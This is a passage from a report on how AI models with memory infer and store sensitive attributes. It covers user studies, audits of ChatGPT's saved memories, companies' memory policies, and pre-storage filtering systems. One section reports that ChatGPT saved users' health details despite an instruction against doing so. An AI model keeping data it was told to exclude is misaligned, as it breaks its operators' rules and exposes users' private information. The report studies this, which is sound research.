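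The most permissive answer is to judge only how an agent uses or discloses an inference. This is practical because outsiders can observe what an agent does but not what it concludes. Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded that her theory needs a "use" parameter, as the computer scientist Anupam Datta had urged. Her reason, though, is that a company can acquire data by taking over another company, even where norms forbid the two to share it. That is also a reason not to rely only on rules about use, because Sam's memory could outlast the company that promised to use it well. People also change their behaviour before any misuse occurs. Nissenbaum points out that patients who fear leaks may lie to doctors or avoid them, and a user who thinks an agent is keeping a file on their health could do the same.

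For an agent with memory, it seems best to judge retention and use together. A guess that the agent neither stores nor acts on does the user very little harm, but stored cues can affect the user in settings they didn't have in mind when they provided those cues.

### Consent and justification

Asking Sam's permission may not solve the problem. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) argues that consent is not enough to protect privacy, because a company cannot give notice of inferences it hasn't thought of yet, and one person's refusal may achieve little if other people agree.

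Barocas and Nissenbaum give the example of the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. Some women had signed up for its baby shower registry, so analysts studied what those women bought and then looked for the same pattern among other customers. Barocas and Nissenbaum use the term "the tyranny of the minority" for this situation, in which a small group's disclosures make everyone else predictable. Language models do this on a larger scale. They learned the link between pre-dawn meals and Ramadan from many people who wrote about it openly, and Sam cannot withdraw what those people wrote.

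The argument is weaker for personal agents in one respect. Target's customers could hardly avoid generating purchase records, whereas Sam can turn off an agent's memory, which makes it harder for the agent to connect the three requests. But Sam would then lose the project deadlines and the date format along with the cues.

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2018) proposes a new data protection right that would make companies justify "high-risk inferences", defined as those that damage privacy or reputation or are hard to verify. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether the data and methods are reliable. The person could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. Wachter and Mittelstadt intend the right to fill a gap, noting that scholars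 dispute the legal status of inferences.

These questions are hard to answer for Sam's agent. Sam's religion is arguably relevant to a menu for Ramadan, but not to a conference booking. Researchers have barely measured how reliably models infer religion from chats. A deeper problem is that the proposal suits a company that has decided to predict something, as Target did. Nobody at the company behind Sam's agent decided to predict religion, but the model may infer it while planning dinner without the company ever knowing. A company could at least justify whole classes of inference in advance, such as dietary needs for meal planning, and test whether its agent goes beyond them.

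### What 18 ChatGPT users thought

Monteiro and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to judge inferences about themselves. They built a tool that read up to 100 of each person's recent conversations, drew inferences from the messages, and scored each inference for sensitivity. Participants could trace each inference back to the messages behind it.

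The tool sorted the inferences into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. In each category, participants picked one inference that stood out to them, and the tool added the most sensitive of the rest. One participant had only one inference about relationships, so the study has 215 ratings instead of 216.

On a five-point scale, participants averaged 4.33 for feeling interested, 1.67 for feeling upset, and about 4 for comfort with the inferences. One participant compared the experience to reading a journal. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

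People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when those inferences also surprised them. Average comfort was 1.74 for the 23 surprising ones and 3.17 for the 12 unsurprising ones. One woman didn't dispute the tool's suggestion that she might be socially isolated, but it bothered her because she hadn't expected the tool to work that out from her conversations.

Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences that they rated inaccurate and 15 that they rated accurate. Some of the inaccurate inferences presented a single request as a habit, or details from a pasted job description as facts about the user. One participant felt that an accurate inference about legal records and gender identity was like a small violation in the current political climate. Participants also judged 23 of the 166 accurate inferences not useful for the system to know. One participant, who used ChatGPT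 mainly for work, saw no reason for it to remember anything about family.

The clearest difference was between recipients:

| Who would use the inference, and for what | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 |
| Third-party tools, to act for the user | 2.34 |

Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the AI company and got something in return, but that neither was true of the other recipients. This is roughly what contextual integrity predicts, although the survey paired each recipient with a different use, so the numbers can't separate the effect of the recipient from the effect of the use. About half of the participants also couldn't distinguish third-party tools that act for them from advertisers, because they found the idea of such tools too abstract. Sam's agent falls between these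 rows because it belongs to the AI company but deals with airlines and caterers.

The study can't show how common these attitudes are. All 18 participants were in the United States, and they were younger and more familiar with AI than most people. They also volunteered to let a research tool read their chats, which probably excluded the most worried people. The 215 inferences were not a random selection, and they came from the researchers' tool, so ChatGPT itself might infer different things. The "identity" category combined health with demographics and occupation, so an average comfort of 4 doesn't mean that people are comfortable when an agent infers their religion or a diagnosis.

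### Inferences that help the user

People in the study tended to be more comfortable with inferences they found useful (rank correlation 0.61). This doesn't prove that usefulness caused the comfort, but several participants said they would put up with some unease in exchange for real help.

Some of the most useful inferences concern health, which is on nearly every list of sensitive attributes. If a user keeps asking for nut-free recipes and once asked how to store an adrenaline injector, an agent that orders them satay because they never mentioned an allergy could put them in hospital. Someone who always asks for step-free routes would probably be glad if the agent checked that a hotel had a lift. And if a user's messages suggest they are thinking about suicide, an agent can respond well only if it infers something about their mental health.

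These cases don't all justify the same kind of memory. The agent needs the allergy information whenever it orders food. For the hotel, it can store "needs step-free access" without guessing at a diagnosis. In the crisis, it needs the inference immediately but may have no reason to keep it for next month's travel booking. A summary of the right to reasonable inferences by Wachter and Mittelstadt includes predictions of imminent suicide attempts among potentially troubling inferences, alongside the use of Facebook data to decide loan eligibility. Predicting a suicide attempt can bring the person immediate help, but the prediction could do them lasting damage if a lender saw it.

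The agent could often ask instead of inferring. Asking "Do you have a nut allergy?" lets the user decide what to disclose and corrects a wrong guess before it causes trouble. Asking "Are you Muslim?" is worse because it reveals the guess to anyone who can see the screen, and the agent doesn't need the answer to plan an alcohol-free dinner.

### What a list of sensitive categories leaves out

Legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that the law should stop giving special protection to listed categories of data. If a list covers only data that states an attribute, a company can keep other data and infer the attribute from it. If the list covers any data that could reveal the attribute, it covers almost everything, and even a person's Friday schedule or grocery order would count as religious data. Solove would instead regulate according to harm and risk, which depend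 on how someone uses the data.

One reply is that a list can apply to conclusions instead of data. A rule against storing "Sam is Muslim" doesn't require anyone to decide whether a free Friday counts as religious data. The rule leaves the cues in place but prevents the agent from storing a guess that it might later treat as fact. Lists are also easier to check than predictions of harm, particularly when the company making the predictions profits from the data. And a harm-based rule also has to deal with inference, because the harm a record can do depends partly on what somebody could infer from it.

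Nissenbaum takes a middle position. She objects to judging privacy by sensitivity alone, but allows that two categories may be enough in a carefully defined setting, such as a hospital that restricts access to mental health records. She also concedes that her own theory has the same difficulty as sensitivity labels: both depend on what data means, and the meaning of cues is often unclear until somebody combines them. The user study supports using categories as defaults. Participants were generally most protective of inferences about relationships and least protective of those about interests, but opinions within each category varied so much that Monteiro and colleagues expect outright bans to restrict too much.

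An agent applying a category list only needs to know what an entry is about. To apply a rule based on norms, it would also need to know who will receive the information, in what role and for what task. It would need to know why the user supplied the cue, because a question about fasting might come from the user's own life, a school assignment or someone else using the account. It would also have to consider how strong the evidence is and how long the user would expect it to keep the information. Even then, the agent might find no settled norm to apply. Nissenbaum acknowledges that new technologies sometimes have no established practice to compare them with, and recommends considering the interests and purposes at stake directly.

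Whether an agent should pass on a detail about someone depends on a task that person may not have requested yet. When the agent writes to memory, it can record that Sam keeps Fridays free and that Sam said so while arranging a calendar. It can't predict whether a later task will involve a travel desk, which needs to know when Sam is unavailable, or a caterer, which doesn't. A write-time rule can therefore preserve where a cue came from, but it can't determine whether passing it on will be appropriate.

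## What do today's assistants remember, and what can users see or delete?

ChatGPT users can download their conversation history, including what ChatGPT saved to memory during those conversations. Researchers have collected these files from hundreds of volunteers, so they have decent evidence about ChatGPT's original list of saved memories, but much less about the summaries that are replacing it. The main sources for other companies' rules are those companies' own help pages.

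### Two audits of saved memories

Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 saved memories from ChatGPT users recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. They obtained their histories under the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, and donated them. Of the 80 participants, about a third lived in the United States and most of the rest in Europe. Only 65 had any saved memories.

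Users had asked for 84 of the entries, or 4%. ChatGPT wrote the other 96% without being asked, and Jarin and colleagues cite this figure. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". They may have missed a few unusually phrased requests, but probably not enough to change the overall finding.

GPT-4o checked each entry for sensitive data, using the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of entries and "special category" data in 7% (151 entries). Special category data is the GDPR's term for information about health, religion, political opinion and a few other subjects. More than half of the 65 people had at least one such entry.

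| Type of special-category data | Share of the 151 entries | Share of the 65 people |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 61% | 35% |
| Sexual orientation | 10% | 17% |
| Philosophical belief | 8% | 15% |
| Political opinion | 2% | 5% |
| Religion | 1% | 3% |

That is about 92 entries on health, three on political opinion and two on religion. One of the health entries, in Italian, records that the user has rheumatoid arthritis. Another lists the weight, symptoms and high blood-sugar reading of a woman who had asked whether she might have diabetes. The audit doesn't compare the entries with how often each subject arose in conversation, so the low numbers for politics and religion could mean that ChatGPT avoided saving such things or that people seldom brought them up.

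All these figures are approximate. Two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time, so the true share of special-category entries could be well above or below 7%.

Dash and colleagues also report psychological information in 52% of entries, most of it less intrusive than the term suggests. Their scheme, from developmental psychology, divides mental states into desires, emotions, beliefs and so on. Of the psychological entries, 73% contained a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Some entries were more personal, such as one recording that a user had been lonely at times despite having friends and family.

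Their finding that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users said is based on word overlap. On average, 84% of an entry's words appear somewhere in the user's history, which includes memories that ChatGPT had already written. An entry could therefore score well by repeating an earlier mistake. When entries were compared with only the message that triggered them, the average overlap was 47%.

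GPT-4o's ratings of whether each entry followed from the user's history are more informative. It rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. For example, when a user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some entries got low ratings only because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. So at most about 9% of entries were over-inferences, far fewer than in MirageBench, where models had to write things like dating profiles. But Dash and colleagues don't combine these ratings with the sensitivity labels, so we can't tell how many of the 92 health entries ChatGPT inferred.

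Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, a 2026 blog post, covers a larger and more international sample of 12,112 saved memories from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. Garimella used GPT-5 to label the memories and calls the analysis a first pass, which took a few hours and cost less than $10. Only 0.6% of the memories showed any sign that the user had asked ChatGPT to save them, and about 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit.

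Garimella counted 84 "highly sensitive" entries, or 0.7%. This category is narrower than the one behind the other audit's 7%, so the two figures don't conflict. It covers things like passwords, medical records, immigration status and mental-health crises, whereas the GDPR's special categories would include even a passing mention of arthritis. There were 23 medical records, and every one that Garimella checked was a specific clinical disclosure, some with drug names and doses. GPT-5 also labelled each entry as stated or inferred, but the post doesn't give the totals.

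Garimella also found two problems that users can't easily spot by reading one entry at a time. First, 703 entries identified people other than the user, such as children, former partners and colleagues, who can't see or delete what ChatGPT holds about them. Second, 17 users had eight or more demographic attributes spread across their entries, even though a single entry about a city or an employer looks harmless.

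### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024. In the announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), it promised to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", unless the user explicitly asked. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) repeats the promise and describes a woman who asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT suggested a fifth because of lab results she had once uploaded, and the nurse agreed. A strict rule against remembering health details could have prevented ChatGPT from making that suggestion.

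The company seems to have applied the rule partly through an instruction to the model. Dash and colleagues cite a copy of GPT-5's system prompt that a third party posted online. They say it forbids storing sensitive data such as race, religion or health unless the user requests it. They still found health entries for about 23 of their 65 participants. Users may have requested some of these entries, but they can't have requested them all, because there were more health entries than requests in the whole dataset.

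OpenAI's help pages are no longer consistent about whether ChatGPT avoids remembering sensitive information. In January 2026, its memory FAQ still had a slightly stronger version of the promise, that OpenAI had *trained* ChatGPT not to remember such information proactively. *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a help page for an end-of-year feature, still had that wording in September 2026. On the current Memory page, OpenAI omits it, warns that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT", and advises people to review their settings or use a temporary chat.

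Both statements could be true, since training can make a behaviour rarer without eliminating it. But they give people different ideas about who is responsible for keeping a diagnosis out of memory, and someone who has read only the older wording has little reason to check whether one is there.

None of this wording mentions inferred information. "Remember" and "share" suggest something the user said, and Sam has shared a wish for pre-dawn meals but not a religion. Read broadly, "sensitive information" would include the conclusion that Sam is Muslim, and a model trained on the rule might well decline to save it, but Sam can't tell that from the help pages. Even that reading doesn't clearly cover an entry about keeping Fridays free.

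### From saved notes to a running summary

Both audits studied saved memories, the list that ChatGPT adds to during a conversation. OpenAI launched the feature in 2024 and writes in the *Dreaming* announcement that it relied on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. That description is hard to reconcile with the audits, which found that users had requested between 0.6% and 4% of entries.

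In April 2025, OpenAI added the first version of dreaming, the background process that draws on many past chats. At first it only supplemented the list. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a more capable version as the basis of ChatGPT's memory, starting with paying users in the United States. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, a news report, describes the result as a prose profile with sections on subjects such as work, hobbies and travel. The profile also changes with time, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

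OpenAI tests the system on carrying useful context forward, following preferences, and staying up to date. According to The Decoder, the score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8%, and the score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. None of the three tests rewards leaving something out. The preference test includes what OpenAI calls "implicit preferences". For example, the system should recommend places near San Francisco to someone who has mentioned living there. This inference is harmless, but a system that gets better at finding useful implications in chats will probably get better at finding sensitive ones too.

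In one of OpenAI's own demonstrations, a user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore, and ChatGPT takes account of the user's "strong AC needs for sleep". A good assistant should remember this preference when suggesting hotels. But people want cold bedrooms for many reasons, some of them medical, so the same memory could also hint at a health condition.

An experiment by Dash and colleagues gives only a rough idea of what wider collection might add. They taught freely downloadable models to imitate how ChatGPT writes memories, then had them extract a memory from every query instead of only from those that had led ChatGPT to save one. The share of entries with personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. The total amount of personal data would have grown much more than that, because there were also many more entries. The estimate is rough because the models don't imitate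 ChatGPT exactly and the new summaries don't keep one entry per query.

Either audit would be harder to repeat on the new system. Dash and colleagues could link each entry to the message that had triggered it, and so judge whether the user had said what the entry claimed. The new system builds its summary in the background from months of chats, so there is no single message to link it to.

### Rules at other companies

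Anthropic has the clearest rule about what an assistant may save, which is that Claude leaves sensitive topics out of memory by default. Users can turn on a setting that lets Claude remember them, and a notice then appears each time it saves a sensitive detail. The setting isn't retroactive, and if the user turns it off, Claude deletes the sensitive entries it has saved. Claude tells the user about the setting the first time it declines to save something because of its topic. Anthropic gives the example of a gluten allergy, which some people would consider private and others are tired of repeating.

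The rule applies to what Claude writes to memory. Chat search has its own setting, and Anthropic doesn't describe a similar exclusion for it. If somebody talked about a diagnosis in March, Claude could have no memory entry about it but still be able to search the conversation in June.

Google is more permissive about storage. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that when memory is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from a person's chats to personalise its replies. The notice also lists "personalised insights" among the data Google collects, in the same category as chat summaries and generated images, so Google counts at least some of Gemini's conclusions about a user as stored data.

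Google also comes closest to publishing a rule on inference. Its Personal Intelligence feature lets Gemini draw on a user's email, photos and other Google data. In Google's *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) writes that Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about health and other sensitive matters, but will discuss them when the user asks. "Aims to" is a weak commitment, and an assumption Gemini doesn't voice might still affect its recommendations. But this wording would at least cover a guess about Sam's religion, which OpenAI's wording doesn't clearly cover.

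Venkatachary is also unusually open about wrong inferences. Gemini may infer that someone likes heavy metal because they bought concert tickets for a brother, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner they have since divorced. It may also miss a user's correction and, for example, recommend another steakhouse a week later. Google trains its models on some of the "inferences used to help answer your prompts", so an inference can be used beyond the conversation in which Gemini made it.

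Microsoft says Copilot "does not remember demographic or other sensitive data". Later on the same page, it makes the weaker claim that Copilot "is designed not to" personalise on the basis of personal attributes, health or politics. It also says it has measures to filter sensitive content out of past conversations. The optional Copilot Health feature is an exception for health information.

Microsoft also advises users not to give Copilot any sensitive data they wouldn't want the company to use, including data that "might reveal" their race, religion, sexual orientation or health. This is one of the few places where a company's wording covers cues, but it leaves users to recognise them. Sam would have to foresee what a request for pre-dawn meals might reveal, and then presumably not ask for the recipes.

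Meta is vaguer about what its assistant, Meta AI, remembers. The assistant saves relevant details automatically, but Meta says users may have to ask explicitly for it to save details on "certain topics". Meta also personalises the assistant with the age and gender in a user's profile, and with interests based on their activity across its apps, so Meta AI can start with inferences about a person who has never told it anything.

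### Advertising and age

A company's limits on using conversations for advertising don't necessarily limit what its assistant remembers. Meta (2025) announced that it would use conversations with its AI to personalise ads, except conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnicity, philosophical beliefs or union membership. MacRumors (2025) reported that users can opt out only by not using the assistant, and gave the example of someone who sees ads for hiking boots after chatting about hiking.

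Meta's exclusion goes by topic, so, like Claude's memory rule, it could miss a conversation about meals to eat before dawn.

| Assistant | Sensitive topics in memory | Chats and advertising |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Can appear if the user shares them | No ads based on data from connected health accounts |
| Anthropic's Claude | Off by default, with an opt-in; a few kinds of information never stored | Not covered on its memory pages |
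| Google's Gemini | May be used for personalisation when memory is on | Chats not used for ads at present |
| Meta AI | Some topics may need an explicit request | Chats used for ads, except on listed topics |
| Microsoft's Copilot | Not remembered, except in Copilot Health | Chat history used for ads if the user's settings allow it |

OpenAI's promise in the ChatGPT entry covers only data that users import from connected health accounts, not health problems they describe in a chat. Microsoft bases ads on Copilot conversations only if both personalised ads and Copilot's personalisation are on, and it never shows personalised ads to signed-in users under 18.

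A company may also have good reason to infer some attributes on purpose. Enforcing a rule like Microsoft's for under-18s requires knowing users' ages, and teenagers have an incentive to lie about theirs. Estimating age from how someone uses the assistant would help, but a company that had promised not to infer any personal attributes couldn't do it. An adult whom the system mistook for a teenager might also have to disclose more personal information to correct the error.

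### Looking, correcting and deleting

Suppose ChatGPT has started suggesting halal restaurants, and Sam wants it to stop. Sam might first check the memory summary, but OpenAI warns that this high-level view may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or drawn from sources it doesn't display individually. Even if the summary doesn't mention religion, ChatGPT may still be using cues about it. The list of sources that sometimes appears below a reply may also leave out some of what shaped the answer.

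If the summary does mention Ramadan, Sam can correct it or select "Don't mention this again". The second option doesn't delete the underlying chats, so Ramadan could still come up.

Deleting information takes more work because saved memories and chats are separate. Deleting a chat can leave behind the memory that came from it, and deleting a memory leaves the chat. OpenAI tells users who want to remove something fully to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check the summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

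These instructions work for a fact the user stated in a particular chat. Sam never stated a religion, so there is no chat in which Sam "first shared" it. To remove the inference, Sam would have to work out that it came from a menu, some recipes and a calendar request, and then delete three useful conversations.

Turning memory off is simpler, but its effect may not last. Past chats remain, and if Sam turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from them. Even while memory is off, OpenAI allows limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

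When a user deletes a conversation with Claude, the memory entries from it remain until the user deletes those too. Claude's older system, which some business customers still have, removes deleted conversations from its summary, but the newer system gives users a clearer list of what Claude has stored. In Gemini, deleting a past chat stops it from influencing later replies, but a deletion in a connected app like Gmail may take days to have an effect. When a user turns off personalisation in Copilot, it discards its memories but keeps the conversations, by default for 18 months.

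ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer some kind of temporary chat that adds nothing to memory. Users then have no memories from that chat to delete, but they have to know beforehand that the conversation will reveal something.

### Can users see an inference coming?

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested whether people can predict what a model will infer. They showed each of 240 adults in the United States four short comments from a synthetic dataset. Each comment allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes, such as location, occupation or relationship status. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute.

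On average, participants succeeded 48% of the time in recognising the attribute that the comment gave away. Random guessing would have scored 40%, because two of the five possible answers counted as a "yes". Participants did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Only 8% got all four right. People who used chatbots every day did no better than people who rarely used them.

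The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT's rewrites, made with a simple prompt, worked 50% of the time, while those from Rescriber, a tool that detects and replaces personal details, worked at most 24% of the time. Most people reworded the comment but left the clue in. For example, one comment implied that its writer was a taxi driver by mentioning that people "respected me driving them around more". A participant reworded this as being taken more seriously when giving people rides, and the model still inferred the job.

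Removing a detail or making it vaguer worked better. Another comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz palace. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace", which wasn't enough to hide the city. One participant did better by rewriting the comment as a local ghost story about an executed man.

People probably find this harder in real conversations. The participants knew the study was about privacy, and when they rewrote a comment, they knew which attribute to hide. Each comment revealed the attribute by itself, whereas Sam would have to notice a pattern across several weeks. But people may be better at spotting what their own messages reveal than at spotting what a stranger's reveal. The eight attributes didn't include health, religion or politics, so the study can't show whether people are more alert to those.

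Software might warn people about inferences they don't foresee. Dash and colleagues propose a tool called Attribution Shield. Before a user sends a message, the tool would predict what ChatGPT might save from it, flag anything sensitive, and suggest safer wording. In their example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

The researchers built two versions of the tool from freely downloadable models, one trained on data from five users and the other shown ten examples. They tested both on about 36 queries that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. GPT-4o judged the rewritten query more private than the original in 94% of cases for the trained version and 100% for the version shown examples. Two of the researchers checked the answers to the rewritten queries by hand and found that they remained useful in 87% and 91% of cases, respectively.

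The test was small, and its goal was fairly easy to meet. GPT-4o had to choose which of two messages attributed less to the user personally, and it will nearly always pick a question without "I". Nobody tested whether a model could still guess that the person asking about cannabis uses it. A more general question can also get a worse answer. The woman who asked about diabetes had mentioned her weight, symptoms and blood sugar because they were relevant to her question.

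Attribution Shield could still prevent some explicit entries, because ChatGPT is less likely to save "User wants to quit cannabis" if nobody has said so. It would help Sam less, because even if Sam asked "What are good meals to eat before dawn?" instead of "What should I eat before dawn this month?", the chat history would still contain a month of such questions.

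## How do rules applied before storage work, and what do they catch?

Developers can apply rules before storage by instructing the model that writes the memories, having a separate classifier check each entry, replacing sensitive values with placeholders, or rewriting the text until a second model can no longer guess the sensitive attribute. In tests, the better systems catch most of the sensitive information that users state outright. Only rewriting targets what users' words imply, and it requires a model to infer the attribute before removing the clues to it.

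### Instructing the memory writer

The simplest rule is an instruction in the memory writer's prompt, with no other check on the result. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several people at once, has two versions of this instruction for writing to a shared memory. The weaker one forbids "personal, confidential, or sensitive information". The stronger one extends this to information that might seem useful and adds "If in doubt, leave it out."

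Neither version defines sensitive information, so the model has to decide what counts. The stronger wording should make it drop more borderline entries, but it has no effect on entries the model has no doubts about, which probably include Sam's free Fridays. Models also break clear instructions, as ChatGPT apparently did when it saved health details that users hadn't asked it to keep.

*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models spot private information when a detailed prompt tells them what to look for. Eleven general-purpose models were given synthetic conversations full of personal details and asked to mark each private item, its type and its level of sensitivity. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 81% recall and 79% precision. GPT-5.2 had 78% recall but only 65% precision, so it marked a lot of text it should have left alone. These scores include partial credit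 for marking the right text but getting its type or level wrong. On a second dataset with far fewer private details, all but the two smallest models scored at least 85% on both measures, and today's models may do better. But every private item was a piece of text in the conversation, so the test measures whether a model can find a stated diagnosis, not whether it can tell that a recipe hints at one.

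### Checking each entry with a classifier

A developer can also have one model propose an entry and a separate classifier score how likely the entry is to break the rule. The system stores the entry only if the score is below a threshold. The developer can then measure the classifier's errors on labelled entries and adjust the threshold.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 entries, of which 300 are sensitive, and the classifier catches 90% of the sensitive entries and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It blocks 270 sensitive entries, misses 30, and blocks 291 harmless ones, so more than half of what it blocks is harmless. Its accuracy is 96.8%, slightly worse than the 97% the developer would get by storing everything.

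A classifier that catches 90% of sensitive entries may also be worse at catching those that only imply an attribute than those that state one. Suppose 200 entries state an attribute and 100 only imply one. If the classifier catches 98% of the first group and 74% of the second, it stops 270 of the 300, but 26 of the 30 it misses only imply the attribute, as Sam's does.

*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested several such gates on 1,079 candidate memories. Chatbot users had judged whether each one should be stored and rejected 300 of them. The original conversations weren't available, so a model wrote a plausible one for each memory.

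The researchers' own gate, also called ConMem, tries to predict what an agent would do with the memory. It works in four steps:

1. A model invents three future requests. The memory should help with one and make no difference to another. The third is a situation where using the memory could go wrong, for example because the request concerns somebody else.
2. The model answers each request twice, once with the memory and once without it.
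3. A judge picks the better answer without knowing which one used the memory. An auditor, which does know, decides whether the memory changed the answer and whether the change was useful, unnecessary or risky.
4. The gate averages the scores for the three requests. It stores the memory if the average is positive and rejects it if the average is negative, and another judge settles ties.

ConMem rejected 39% of the entries that users didn't want stored and 11% of those they did. It made the right decision 75% of the time, whereas storing everything would have been right 72% of the time. It caught 21 of the 55 over-inferences, but only 3 of the 11 entries that the benchmark labels "privacy overuse". A competing gate, A-MAC, rejected just 13% of the unwanted entries. A gate adapted from MemoryBank rejected 70% of them, but it also rejected a third of the entries that users wanted. When Zhang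 and colleagues ran ConMem on GPT-5.6 instead of Qwen3.8, it rejected about 55% of the unwanted entries, judging by its scores.

ConMem keeps too much partly because it rewards usefulness. Suppose the candidate memory is "Sam is Muslim". It earns 1 point for improving a restaurant suggestion and none for a spreadsheet task, where it makes no difference. In the third request, the agent books travel through Sam's employer and orders a Muslim meal. If the auditor model flags this as risky, the gate subtracts 1.5 points and rejects the memory. Otherwise, the total stays positive and the gate stores it. The decision therefore depends on one model identifying that an employer shouldn't learn Sam's religion this way.

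*A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes HealthJev, a health assistant that sorts information more finely. After each conversation, it is designed to decide whether to save a detail as a lasting fact, save it as a one-off event, use it to revise a procedure such as meal planning, or leave it out. For example, it should save an allergy as a lasting fact but keep a passing symptom out of the user's profile.

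The survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists HealthJev among systems that protect privacy by controlling what enters memory. But HealthJev's classifier, JevGate, screens the lessons that the agent draws from past cases and rejects those that are wrong or too vague to reuse. On 600 test lessons, half of them good, it agreed with the reference label 73.5% of the time. In the main experiments, it admitted 82% of the lessons. Its input also included the correct answer to each case, an advantage that a privacy gate would lack because nobody could give it the correct answer about, for example, Sam's religion.

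Li and colleagues tested privacy with 20 simulated patients, based on real hospital records, who each talked to the assistant daily for 90 days. They checked whether the agent avoided storing sensitive everyday details, but an AI judge combined privacy with recall, accuracy and three other qualities in a single daily score, so there is no separate figure for privacy. HealthJev averaged 0.668 out of 1 and the next best system 0.634. The patients also reported their medical facts outright, rather than leaving the agent to infer them. HealthJev's most transferable result is its speed. JevGate typically took 86 milliseconds per decision, so a small classifier can check every entry without slowing an agent down.

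### Replacing sensitive values with placeholders

Chen and colleagues built MemPrivacy for cases where a user wants the agent to know something but doesn't want the company's servers to hold it. A small model on the user's device checks each message before it is sent, replaces each sensitive item with a typed placeholder such as "EMAIL_1", and keeps a list of the originals on the device. The cloud model writes memories and replies using only the placeholders, and the device restores the real values before the user sees the reply.

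MemPrivacy sorts personal information into four levels. The highest covers passwords and other credentials. The second covers information that could cause serious harm, such as medical records and religious beliefs, and the third covers identifying details such as names and addresses. The lowest covers generic preferences and habits, which MemPrivacy doesn't mask.

The best of the on-device models reached a recall and a precision of about 87% on the synthetic conversations, ahead of every general-purpose model. Chen and colleagues then measured how many questions about the users three memory systems could still answer:

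| Memory system | No masking | Typed placeholders | Placeholders without a type | Values blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65% | 64% | 59% | 39% |
| Mem0 | 69% | 68% | 64% | 27% |
| Memobase | 39% | 38% | 34% | 22% |

Typed placeholders barely reduce usefulness because they preserve the role that each value plays. But that role can itself be sensitive. A placeholder for a medical condition reveals to the cloud model that the user has one, and the surrounding words may narrow down which. Chen and colleagues define the privacy risk as the chance that an attacker recovers a protected value, but they measure how well their model finds the values to protect. They didn't have an attacker try to guess what the placeholders stood for.

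*What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes SP-Mem, a system that divides an agent's memory into two stores. SP-Mem extracts facts from a message and labels any private values in them. It then replaces each value with something less precise: an alias for a name, a partly masked number, a range for an income, or a more general description. The less precise version goes into the memory that the agent normally searches. The exact value goes into a protected store, and SP-Mem retrieves it only if a task needs it and the user agrees.

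SP-Mem found 99.2% of the private values in conversations with 100 synthetic users, and 96.5% of what it flagged was private. When a task required only the user's preferences, exact private values appeared in 0.33% of its replies, compared with 16% when the model had the full conversation history. A GPT-4.1 judge rated SP-Mem's replies as good as or better than those of three ordinary memory systems in at least 77% of comparisons.

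These figures cover 37 types of private value, including names, diagnoses and bank balances, but not religion, political opinion or sexual orientation. SP-Mem treats food as a non-private preference, so it would store Sam's pre-dawn meals unchanged, and the 99.2% doesn't cover them. The exposure rate also counts only exact values, so a reply that mentioned a "chronic joint condition" wouldn't count as exposing a user's rheumatoid arthritis. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether someone could infer private facts from the softened versions or over several conversations.

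MemPrivacy comes closer to protecting Sam, because it would mask "I'm Muslim" as a religious belief. But it would probably class eating before dawn as a habit and send it to the cloud. Both systems protect values that somebody has stated. Lin and colleagues add that several placeholders appearing together, or the agent's own actions, can still reveal an attribute.

### Rewriting until a second model fails

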